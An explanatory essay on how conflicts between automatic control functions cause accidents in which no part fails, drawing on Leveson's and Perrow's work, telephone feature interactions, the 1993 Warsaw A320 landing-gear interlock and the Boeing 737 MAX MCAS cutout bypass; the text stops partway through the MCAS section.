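# How designers of automated control systems miss conflicts between competing objectives

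## What a conflict between automatic functions is

An automatic control function measures a physical quantity and acts on a machine to keep that quantity where its designers want it, without a person deciding each step. Cars, aircraft, ships and power stations all contain many such functions. Engineers build each one to meet an objective, such as holding a speed or keeping a bearing from overheating. Most of the time these objectives are compatible. An objective conflict occurs when an action that serves one function's objective defeats another's. Such a conflict can wreck a machine even when every part works to specification, so engineers who test the parts one at a time may find nothing wrong.

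### The control loop

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop. A sensor measures the state of the system being controlled, which engineers call the controlled process. A controller compares the measurement with a target or limit and chooses a command, and an actuator, such as a valve, motor or brake, carries it out. The sensor then measures the effect, which closes the loop.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds her account of accidents on this loop. Her 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, lists four conditions for control, which she takes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of the process. A thermostat's model needs little more than the current temperature and the built-in assumption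 that heating raises it. The controller uses its model to choose commands, but the model can be wrong. In Leveson's example, operators at several plants, including the Three Mile Island nuclear station, received a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the wiring detected only that power had reached the valve.

A machine ends up with many control loops because no single team can design all of it. Manufacturers divide the work, buy some parts from suppliers, and add functions years apart. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) describes an electronic gear shifter that a German supplier designed and a car maker had to fit into its vehicle. The lever gave drivers so little feedback about the selected gear that a driver could get out of a car that was not in park. Another manufacturer used a similar shifter, but its car had separate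 software that set the parking brake when the driver got out. The shifter's safety therefore depended on the rest of the car, which the supplier's engineers did not control.

Control loops that share a machine can also interact through the physical world, without being wired together. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a house with an automatic heater, ceiling fan and window opener. Each device follows a sensible rule, but the fan may push the heater's warm air out through the window. To specify exactly how the heater affects room temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, some aerodynamics and how the other two devices behave.

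### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson distinguishes component-failure accidents, which begin when a part breaks, from what she calls system accidents, which arise from how parts affect one another. Accidents are traditionally pictured as component failures, which engineers have good ways to address, using stronger parts and spare parts that take over. A plainer name for a system accident is "interaction accident."

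Her clearest example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. This rule is reasonable, since a computer that has just detected a fault may not have enough information to make changes safely. One day the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

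No part had failed, and more reliable parts would have changed nothing. The objective of holding still during a fault had defeated the objective of keeping the reactor cool, in a state of the plant that lasts perhaps a few minutes per batch. Leveson's remedy is a constraint on the software: water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the water valve must always open first. (It has to mean enough water. In the accident a little was already flowing.)

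The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, shows how a late change can introduce a conflict. According to Thomas's reconstruction, sensors on the landing legs sent a momentary signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. The software treated this signal as touchdown and shut down the descent engines, as it was designed to do on touchdown, and the craft hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. The original plan was to start the software after the legs had unfolded, when the stray signal would have been harmless, but engineers moved the start earlier to reduce the load on the processor.

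The line between the two sorts of accident depends partly on how complete the specification was. A sceptic could call software that mistakes an unfolding leg for the surface of Mars simply faulty, and the same program would count as a failed component if the written requirements had told the programmers to ignore signals from leg deployment. The distinction is still useful to a designer because it changes where to look. Leveson describes reliability as a property of a part and safety as a property of the whole. An engineer can state how often a valve will do what its specification requires, but nobody can say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

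### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Two decades earlier, the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* that in some systems two or more failures, often trivial ones, will combine in ways that designers, procedures and training could not have anticipated. Two properties make a system prone to this. The first is interactive complexity, the tendency of parts to affect one another along unplanned paths. In a passage reproduced in Collins's *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes the resulting problem as "something that never occurred to the designers". The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast, are hard to stop and leave no slack for recovery. Perrow holds that accidents in a system with both properties are "normal", meaning inescapable, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because each new alarm or backup can also interact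 with other parts.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize this theory for its narrow definitions, ambiguous key concepts and confusion of reliability with safety. The two accounts also lead to different advice. If Perrow is right about a given technology, the choice is to simplify it, loosen the coupling between its parts or do without it. Leveson thinks engineers can identify the constraints that a system needs and build them in. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, is based on that belief.

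An accident shows that nobody acted on the conflict in advance, but someone might still have been able to foresee it. In the reactor case, a reviewer with only a diagram of the plant could have asked the decisive question, which was what would happen if a fault signal arrived while the cooling flow was still rising. Finding that question in advance is difficult because there are so many of the same form.

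### Lessons from the telephone

Telephone engineers met this problem early and counted instances of it. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let companies add optional services, called features. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature interaction as some way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining what the whole system does.

The standard example involves call forwarding and call waiting. Suppose a customer subscribes to both and is already talking when a second call arrives. Call forwarding, set to act on a busy line, would send the new caller to another number. Call waiting would hold the new caller on this line and play a tone, so that the customer can switch between the two conversations. Each feature is correct on its own, but the exchange cannot do both things at once with the same call. Neither feature's description specifies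 which should happen, and manufacturers have chosen differently. Avaya's *Interactions for Precedence Call Waiting* (2012) describes an exchange that plays the tone first and forwards the call after a timeout. In another maker's manual, which ManualsLib hosts under the title *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*, a feature that forwards all calls takes precedence over call waiting. The features differ slightly between the two products, but both makers had to write a rule for how the pair should interact.

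*Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight common telephone features, which make 28 possible pairs. Existing specifications already described interactions in 20 of those pairs, 37 interactions in all. The eight features are not a random sample, and the count includes only interactions that someone had noticed and written down. Still, it suggests that functions that act on the same thing may usually interact. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of functions. Kästner and colleagues mention a self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo, that combines 18 machine-learned models, which make 153 pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

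Most interactions are not dangerous. Zave argues that many are helpful, and that whether an interaction is good or bad often depends on what people want. Designers have to find the harmful ones and then decide what the machine should do.

### Three ways to combine objectives

Designers who know about a conflict have three basic ways of handling it, and an invented example shows how they differ. A factory has one large pump that supplies cooling water to the production line and also feeds the fire main, the pipe that supplies the sprinklers and hydrants. A pump overheats and ruins its seals if it runs with very little water passing through it, so the manufacturer has fitted a protective shutdown, also called a trip, which automatically stops the pump whenever flow stays below 10 litres a second. Normally this does no harm, because low flow means that nobody needs water. One night, with production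 stopped, a small fire opens two sprinklers, which together draw 3 litres a second. Because this flow is below the limit, the shutdown stops the pump and cuts off water to the sprinklers.

A priority rule states which function prevails when two demand incompatible actions. Here, the rule might be to ignore the low-flow shutdown if the fire panel reports a fire. The designer could get the same effect with an interlock, a rule that blocks an action until stated conditions are met, by blocking the shutdown until the panel reports all clear. The pump then keeps supplying the sprinklers, though it may be destroyed. Zimmer and Atlee (2005) note in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features* that many approaches to feature interaction rely on priority. A priority rule is easy to read and test, but it covers only the pairs of functions that the designer listed, and it works only if its trigger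 occurs. If a watchman opens a hydrant before any detector has detected smoke, the panel reports nothing and the pump still stops.

Giving one function priority also discards the other's objective completely. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, call this "winner-takes-all" and note that when both functions are critical, either choice may be unsafe. In their example, a drone is carrying a donated organ. One function flies it to the hospital by the fastest route, while another lands it at the nearest safe place if the battery falls below 10 per cent. If landing has priority, the drone survives but the organ may spoil. They propose relaxing both requirements just enough to make them compatible, for instance by flying a little slower and landing at 8 per cent, with a fixed minimum for the battery limit. For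 the pump, this would mean lowering the flow limit to 2 litres a second for a while and accepting some wear.

A weighted sum replaces the list of rules with a single score. The designer multiplies each objective by a weight, adds the results, and has the controller choose the action with the highest score. Let a ruined pump count as a loss of 1 and a fire without water as a loss of 50. Suppose that running on at low flow carries a 0.6 chance of ruining the pump, that stopping it carries none, and that the controller puts the chance of a fire at *p*. Then:

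- running scores −1 × 0.6 = −0.6
- stopping scores −50 × *p*

The controller keeps the pump running if *p* is above 0.012. On an ordinary night, *p* might be 0.001, so stopping scores −0.05 and the pump stops. With a smoke signal and *p* at 0.5, stopping scores −25 and the pump runs. Unlike a priority rule, this method can handle degrees of evidence. But the decision depends on two numbers that somebody had to guess, which makes it harder to see. Had the designer given fire a weight of 1, the pump would stop even when a fire was as likely as not, since stopping would score −0.5 and running −0.6. A weighted sum also always lets a large enough gain on one objective outweigh any loss on the other.

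A constraint is a limit the controller must respect even when breaking it would bring some benefit. Leveson's simplest example is a machine whose power must never be on while its access door is open. For the pump, the designer might require that pressure in the fire main never fall below a set value. The controller may then do anything that keeps the pressure up. It might be able to open a bypass that returns water to the tank, which gives the pump enough flow while keeping pressure for the sprinklers. If there is no bypass and minimum flow is also a constraint, no action satisfies both limits. Someone must then decide which limit takes priority, which again requires a priority rule. Real designs mix the methods for this reason. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) expresses the rules between telephone features as constraints on order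 and combination, and also gives a version with weights.

All three methods share a weakness. A designer who has never thought of a small fire on a quiet night will not write a priority for it, make a useful estimate of *p* or set a pressure limit.

Some controllers are trained by trial and error, usually in a simulation, instead of being written by hand. This is called reinforcement learning. After each action the controller receives a number, the reward, and the training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. When several objectives matter, the reward is often a weighted sum of them, so the designer still chooses the weights. But the learned behaviour also depends on which situations came up in training. If no simulated night included a small fire, a controller for this pump would learn to always stop at low flow, even with a weight of 50 on fire.

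### What accident reports can and cannot show

Most knowledge of real objective conflicts comes from accident investigations. A good report can establish which function acted, on what measurement, and what that prevented another function from doing. With recorded data, it can also establish the sequence of events, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Investigators can often obtain design records too, which may show whether engineers had considered the situation and what they decided, but reports often lack detail on this. When Leveson analysed a set of aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the software requirements were wrong or why nobody caught the error.

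Accident reports cannot show how often the same design choice did no harm, so accident counts do not measure how often conflicts occur. If a thousand factories have the pump described above and one burns down, investigators will write about that one and not about the pumps that the shutdown saved. Their report is therefore poor evidence on whether the shutdown was a bad idea overall. Less serious incidents do sometimes come to light. A year before the Bhopal chemical disaster, a similar leak happened at the plant without the same catastrophic consequences.

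Investigators also partly choose which causes to identify. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, in Colombia. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo, but typed "R" into the navigation computer and got a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a skipped check by the crew, different identifiers on the charts and in the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Each is plausible and logically sufficient. Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) go further in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, calling the finding of a cause a psychological or social process that can never be completely free of bias.

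Hindsight makes this worse. Once a reader knows that the sprinklers ran dry, the low-flow limit looks like an obvious mistake, but before the accident it was one sensible setting among hundreds. Perrow's category of system accidents has the same problem. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, he separates system accidents from component-failure accidents by whether the designers had anticipated the interaction, and people usually judge that after the event. The best available check is a document written before the accident, such as a hazard analysis, a test report or a warning from an earlier incident, because its writers did not know the outcome.

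## Warsaw 1993: braking systems that waited for proof of landing

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 64 passengers and six crew, landed at Warsaw in a rainstorm. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched, none of its three braking systems worked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and one pilot and one passenger died. Poland's official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) covers the landing second by second. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, apart from worn tyres. The crash was an interaction accident, in which an interlock that keeps braking devices from operating in flight also kept them from operating on the runway.

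### What the devices do on the ground and in the air

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that swing up after landing. They remove much of the wing's lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. The wheel brakes need this weight to work well, because a lightly loaded tyre slides. Thrust reversers slow the aircraft by turning part of each engine's airflow forwards.

Spoilers that extend in the air make an aircraft drop. Airbus describes a landing in which the aircraft bounced and the pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle before it came down again. That extended the ground spoilers, and the aircraft hit the runway nose first. The nose wheels broke off and one went into an engine. On the A320 family, a thrust lever above idle blocks the spoilers, according to Airbus instructions in EASA's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2008), so pulling the levers back can remove the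 last condition keeping them retracted. Braking the wheels before touchdown is also dangerous, because wheels that touch down locked will skid and may burst their tyres.

A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can be far more dangerous. On 26 May 1991 Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, was climbing away from Bangkok when its left reverser deployed without a command from the pilots. All 223 people on board died. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER* explains that the reversed air spilled over the wing and disrupted the flow that produces lift. The *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), by Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee, describes simulations with a 25 per cent loss of lift, in which the aircraft rolled past 90 degrees within five seconds. Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could recover in these simulations only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds. The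 simulations extrapolated from low-speed wind-tunnel tests, and Boeing thought the true loss of lift was smaller.

Before this accident, engineers had good reason to think an aircraft could survive thrust reversal in flight. Airlines had reported more than 100 cases without a serious loss of control. Boeing had also tested one on the 767, but at low speed and with the engine idling. The 767's engines sat closer to the wing than those on older types, which changed where the reversed air went.

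The 767 already had an interlock. In flight, a circuit that sensed whether the aircraft was in the air or on the ground normally kept a hydraulic valve closed, which left the reversers without power. But Boeing had also added auto-restow, which opened the valve, even in flight, to push a reverser shut if it crept slightly out of position. With the valve open, a second fault, such as a short circuit or dirt in another valve, could open the reverser instead. Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee never positively identified the cause of the deployment. If the sequence did begin with auto-restow, a function meant to keep the reverser closed had removed a barrier against its opening. Boeing later designed a third lock, which the FAA made compulsory.

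### The interlock as a set of conditions

No sensor measures "landed" directly, so the A320's designers used two substitutes. Each main landing-gear leg contains a shock absorber that shortens under load, and a switch registers this once the leg carries about 6,300 kg. Other sensors measure how fast the wheels turn, which the computers express as a speed along the ground. The Main Commission gives these conditions:

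- Ground spoilers extend if the pilots have selected them AND EITHER (left leg carries at least 6,300 kg AND right leg carries at least 6,300 kg) OR (left wheels exceed 72 knots AND right wheels exceed 72 knots).
- Thrust reversers deploy if the pilots have selected them AND left leg carries at least 6,300 kg AND right leg carries at least 6,300 kg.
- Wheel brakes work if the pilots press the pedals AND the wheels on both sides turn faster than 0.8 × V₀.

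V₀ is a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, normally equal to the aircraft's ground speed. Elsewhere the commission gives 72 knots as the threshold for the brakes too. Requiring both legs prevents one faulty switch, or a brief touch on one side, from releasing the reversers. The pilots could not override the conditions for spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

### Thirty-four seconds

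Aircraft landing ahead of flight 2904 had reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind over a short distance. Windshear can suddenly reduce an aircraft's airspeed close to the ground, so pilots add extra speed on approach. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots extra if the runway was long enough, which for this aircraft meant 150 knots instead of 130. The tower reported a wind that would have given a mild headwind and some crosswind, but a cold front was crossing the airport and the wind had shifted to a tailwind.

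At 50 feet, the A320's airspeed was 159 knots, and the tailwind raised its ground speed to 172 knots. The pilot held a slight bank to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The ground speed was then 170 knots, so the aircraft had about 70 per cent more energy to lose than if it had landed at 130 knots in still air.

| Seconds after first touch | Event | Ground speed (knots) | Runway left (metres) |
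|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right leg registers load | 170 | 2,030 |
| 3 | Nose wheel down | 164 | 1,772 |
| 4 | Pilots select full reverse | 164 | 1,688 |
| 9 | Left leg registers load | 154 | 1,275 |
| 11 | Spoilers fully extended | 148 | 1,120 |
| 12 | Reversers start to move | 144 | 1,044 |
| About 13 | Wheel brakes start to work | 136 | 970 |
| 14 | Full reverse thrust | 132 | 900 |
| 31 | End of runway | 72 | 0 |
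| 34 | Collision with embankment | 58 | – |

For the first nine seconds after touchdown, only the right landing gear leg carried enough load, so the reversers, which needed load on both legs, stayed closed. The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels were spinning fast enough, but that too required both sides. The left wheels were in the air or barely touching the runway, and the right wheels were sliding on water instead of spinning up. The pilot pressed the brake pedals immediately after the first touch, felt no braking and asked his colleague to help. By the time the left leg registered load, the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres down the runway.

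The spoilers and reversers then started to work within about three seconds, and the brakes followed once the wheels were spinning fast enough. So the logic did what its designers had specified, both during the delay and after it. The commission calculated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway.

### The assumption that failed

The designers had treated a load of 6,300 kg on each main leg, or fast-turning wheels on both sides, as proof of landing. The load test can fail because the wing still produces lift after the wheels touch. Clive Leyman, who had earlier been in charge of A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, calculated the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. When the nose wheel came down, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wing was still supporting 49.5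 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but the two main legs needed 12.6 tonnes between them to pass the test. Leyman estimates that even with the wings level, the pilots would have waited about four seconds for enough lift to disappear.

This made the spoiler condition partly circular. Spoilers put weight on the wheels by removing lift, but the interlock prevented them from extending until much of that weight was already there.

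On a dry runway, the wheel-speed test could have confirmed the landing even with too little weight on the wheels. At Warsaw, the light load, standing water and worn tyres caused aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides up on a film of water and stops gripping. Excess lift could therefore defeat both tests for landing, even though they looked like alternatives. The same storm also caused most of the other contributing conditions. Windshear warnings led the crew to add speed, the front brought the tailwind and the rain, and banking against a crosswind put one side of the landing gear down first.

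A less extreme landing would probably have hidden the problem. Leyman calculates that with 20 knots of extra airspeed, a 10-knot tailwind and the wings level, both legs would have registered load and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres. He puts the limit of the logic at 23 knots above normal approach speed, which was 3 knots above Lufthansa's maximum and 8 above the 15 knots extra that Airbus's own manual allowed. The windshear procedure kept the aircraft fast to protect it, but the interlock worked only if the aircraft was slow enough, and a 3-knot margin is very little in gusty weather.

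### How the investigators divided responsibility

The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" after the windshear warning. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operating manual gave too little information on how extra speed lengthens a landing.

The pilots could be faulted for not abandoning the landing while there was still time, since their instruments showed a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots and they had talked about the changing wind. But they had also been given poor information. The tower's wind data were out of date, and the airport's recorded weather broadcast predicted no significant change. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to fly the approach 20 knots faster but gave no method for calculating the longer landing distance.

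The findings and recommendations discuss the runway, but the statement of causes does not. Water covered the runway unevenly, and the embankment stood about 100 metres beyond its end, in line with it. Poland's published description of the airport omitted the embankment. The commission asked the authorities to add it and to improve the weather service. It asked Lufthansa to put corrections for extra speed into the manual, and Airbus to study an emergency override for spoilers and reversers.

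Leyman applies a US Air Force definition, under which a cause is anything whose correction would have prevented the accident or reduced the harm. The crew's decisions, the aircraft's design and the state of the runway all qualify, and he sees no use in singling one out. His former job is some reason to be cautious about how he weighs the design, but he publishes the numbers behind his judgement and accepts that the logic deserves criticism. His definition is the more useful one for an engineer looking for something to change, because it does not require choosing between correcting the pilots and correcting the interlock.

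### Would a looser interlock have been better?

One option is to accept load on one main leg and the nose leg, as Leyman says the larger Airbus A330 and A340 do. At Warsaw this would have released the spoilers and reversers six seconds, or almost 500 metres, earlier. With this as the only change, Leyman's figures give a stopping distance of 2,745 metres, which is 55 metres short of the runway's end. He had to estimate some of the inputs, so the aircraft might still have overrun the runway, though at a much lower speed. His discussion gives a shorter distance of 2,510 metres, but his table shows that this figure also assumes no aquaplaning.

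The looser rule would not by itself have released a reverser at the height where Lauda 004 broke apart, because no leg carries load there. The danger at altitude comes from false signals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each leg's switch falsely registers load on one flight in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance of a false "landed" signal is then:

- both main legs: 1 in 100 million
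- nose leg and either main leg: about 2 in 100 million
- either main leg alone: about 2 in 10,000

Moving from the first rule to the second doubles a tiny risk, while accepting a single main leg multiplies it by about 20,000. Even with a false signal, nothing would move without a reverse command. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which the Lauda investigation gives reason to doubt. The FAA notes that wires for the 767's two supposedly separate locks ran through the same bundles, where one fault might have affected both.

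A looser rule is risky even if every sensor works, because an aircraft that touches briefly and bounces may meet the condition and then be flying again. SKYbrary's *A320, Copenhagen Denmark, 2022* describes an A320 that bounced several times before its reversers deployed. The captain decided to take off again, but the left wheels were off the ground when he applied thrust. The engine software allowed a reverser to close only with weight on the wheels, so the left one stayed open. The crew briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided leaving the runway before they climbed away on one engine. A weight-on-wheels condition had kept a reverser open in the air, the state that the A320's interlock at Warsaw was meant to prevent. Releasing reversers sooner after touchdown would leave pilots less time to abandon a landing safely.

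The override that the Polish investigators wanted Airbus to study would loosen the interlock in a different way. It would probably have helped at Warsaw, where the pilots had selected reverse and were pressing the brakes. But it would also let a pilot deploy a reverser at any height, and pilots can misjudge a landing too. The investigators concluded that this crew wrongly believed both main legs were on the runway.

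Airbus seems to have chosen something in between. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa recommended less flap in extreme weather as a temporary measure, which reduces the lift left after touchdown. He also heard that Airbus had introduced logic to remove part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leave enough for the aircraft to take off again. A reply to chrislamb's pilots' forum post *A 320 question* (2010) gives a matching account from the flight manual, in which the spoilers extend partly when one main leg registers load and the pilots have selected reverse. These accounts are thin evidence for the exact design, but the principle is sound and resembles the relaxed requirements that Chu and colleagues proposed for the drone. Partial extension does limited harm if the aircraft has only bounced, and if it has landed, losing some lift presses the other leg onto the runway,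 which helps to meet the stricter condition for the rest of the braking.

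## Boeing 737 MAX: a cutout bypassed so that another function could work

At Warsaw, an interlock blocked actions that the pilots needed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers bypassed an interlock because it would have blocked a new automatic function. When a false sensor reading triggered that function, the pilots lacked a protection that earlier 737s had.

Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground near Ejere soon after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. The cutout was bypassed so that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could work. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives the most detailed account of the design.

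### What MCAS was for

A 737 pilot has two ways to raise or lower the nose. Moving the control column forwards or back tilts the elevators, the hinged panels at the rear of the tail. An electric motor can also pivot the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing that holds the elevators, through about 17 degrees. To trim the aircraft, pilots run this motor with switches on the control wheel until they no longer have to push or pull on the column.

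The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found during preliminary design that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, since a pilot could then pull too far without noticing.

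MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser nose-down at high angles, so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise the nose further. Its objective was to give the column the right feel, although Reuters and other news organisations called it an anti-stall system.

### Sensor, rate and repetition

MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The MAX measures this angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that line up with the airflow. It also has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one each time the aircraft was powered up.

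Once active, MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second. When the angle of attack fell, it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS began another nose-down movement from the stabiliser's current position. According to KNKT, this design assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim.

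In the original design, one MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed, where a given stabiliser movement has less effect. The limit rose to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed. A full low-speed movement took about nine seconds. KNKT calculated that two such movements, if uncorrected, would move the stabiliser to its nose-down stop.

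### The conflict with the column cutout

Every 737 has column cutout switches, which stop the stabiliser motor from opposing the pilot. If the pilot pulls the column back to raise the nose, the switches interrupt any electrical command to move the stabiliser nose-down. The pilot can therefore stop a stray stabiliser movement by moving the column against it.

In manual flight, an aircraft usually reaches a high angle of attack because the pilot is pulling back, so the cutout would have blocked MCAS in the situation for which Boeing had designed it. Boeing therefore modified the switches on the first officer's side so that a backward pull did not trigger the cutout while MCAS was active. Once MCAS stopped, the cutout worked normally again.

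So Boeing's engineers had found this conflict and resolved it by giving MCAS priority. That makes sense when the aircraft is really approaching a stall. But a high reading from a single angle-of-attack vane could activate MCAS. If that reading was false, it both started the nose-down movement and disabled the simplest way of stopping it.

Pilots had two other defences. Their trim switches overrode MCAS, but it could start again five seconds later. They could also cut power to the stabiliser motor with a pair of switches behind the thrust levers. That stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. A pilot who cut the power before undoing the nose-down movement therefore had to undo it by hand.

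### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October, mechanics in Denpasar fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a repaired left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT thinks the repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated it. The aircraft flew to Jakarta with this fault that night as flight 043, and a different crew took off in it the next morning as flight 610, with the fault still present.

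| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane above right vane | about 21° | about 21° | 59° |
| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew cut power to the stabiliser motor | after 3 min 40 s and 12 activations | never | after the second activation |
| Outcome | landed in Jakarta | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

On flight 043 the first officer was flying and found the column "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut the power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta. The captain's entry in the maintenance log covered disagreements between the instruments but not the stabiliser's movements. The crew of flight 610 did not discuss the aircraft's earlier problems before they left.

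On flight 610, the captain pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first acted. At MCAS's rate, the stabiliser had moved about half a degree by then. On an earlier 737, his pull would have interrupted the command, but on the MAX the stabiliser kept moving for the full 10 seconds. A working cutout would have kept that first movement small, although MCAS could perhaps have resumed whenever he relaxed his pull.

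The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down more than 20 times. The captain kept control by trimming nose-up each time. He then handed control to the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The next activation moved the stabiliser by 2.0 degrees, and the first officer reversed only 0.2. As the uncorrected nose-down trim accumulated, the pull on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 for a brief two-handed pull, and the aircraft still descended.

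On the Ethiopian flight, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributes this to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the vane. The captain partly reversed the first MCAS movement and fully reversed the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew then cut the power to the trim motor and had to keep pulling back on the control column to hold level flight. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, so the power was probably back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and the nose dropped.

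Investigators disagree about how much this crew contributed. The Ethiopian bureau that led the inquiry blamed only Boeing in EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. France's investigators, BEA (2023), accepted the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but objected to its treatment of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first acted. The dispute matters less for the design, because Boeing's safety case depended on what ordinary crews would do, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights.

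### What the hazard assessment left out

Boeing first assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation in late 2012, in a moving flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, instead of simulating a faulty vane. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop, and they could recover with the column alone.

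Boeing classified the hazard as "major" in normal flight, one step below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". It based this rating on assumptions about pilots, listed in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and, where necessary, follow a procedure they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance supported them. According to KNKT, Boeing also followed FAA guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds.

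The Lion Air captains responded within about three seconds of the first activation by pulling on the column. On flight 610, the captain used the trim switches only after MCAS had finished its 10-second movement. KNKT considers this delay understandable because the crew were reacting to a heavy column and did not know that MCAS existed.

They also had much more to deal with than the pilots in the simulator. The faulty vane set off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and produced false speed and altitude readings on the captain's side. Messages then warned that the readings on the two sides disagreed. The stall warning also conflicted with instruments that showed the aircraft fairly level and flying fairly fast. KNKT suggests that the shaker's noise may also have covered the sound of the trim wheel turning.

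These alarms led the crew of flight 610 to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which they could not finish. One step was to compare the speed indicators once the aircraft was stable and in trim, but MCAS kept putting it out of trim. The comparison would not have identified an unreliable indicator anyway, because the two speeds differed by about 15 knots and the checklist required a difference of more than 20. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser would have stopped MCAS, but pilots learn to expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously, and MCAS moved it in bursts and paused when they trimmed.

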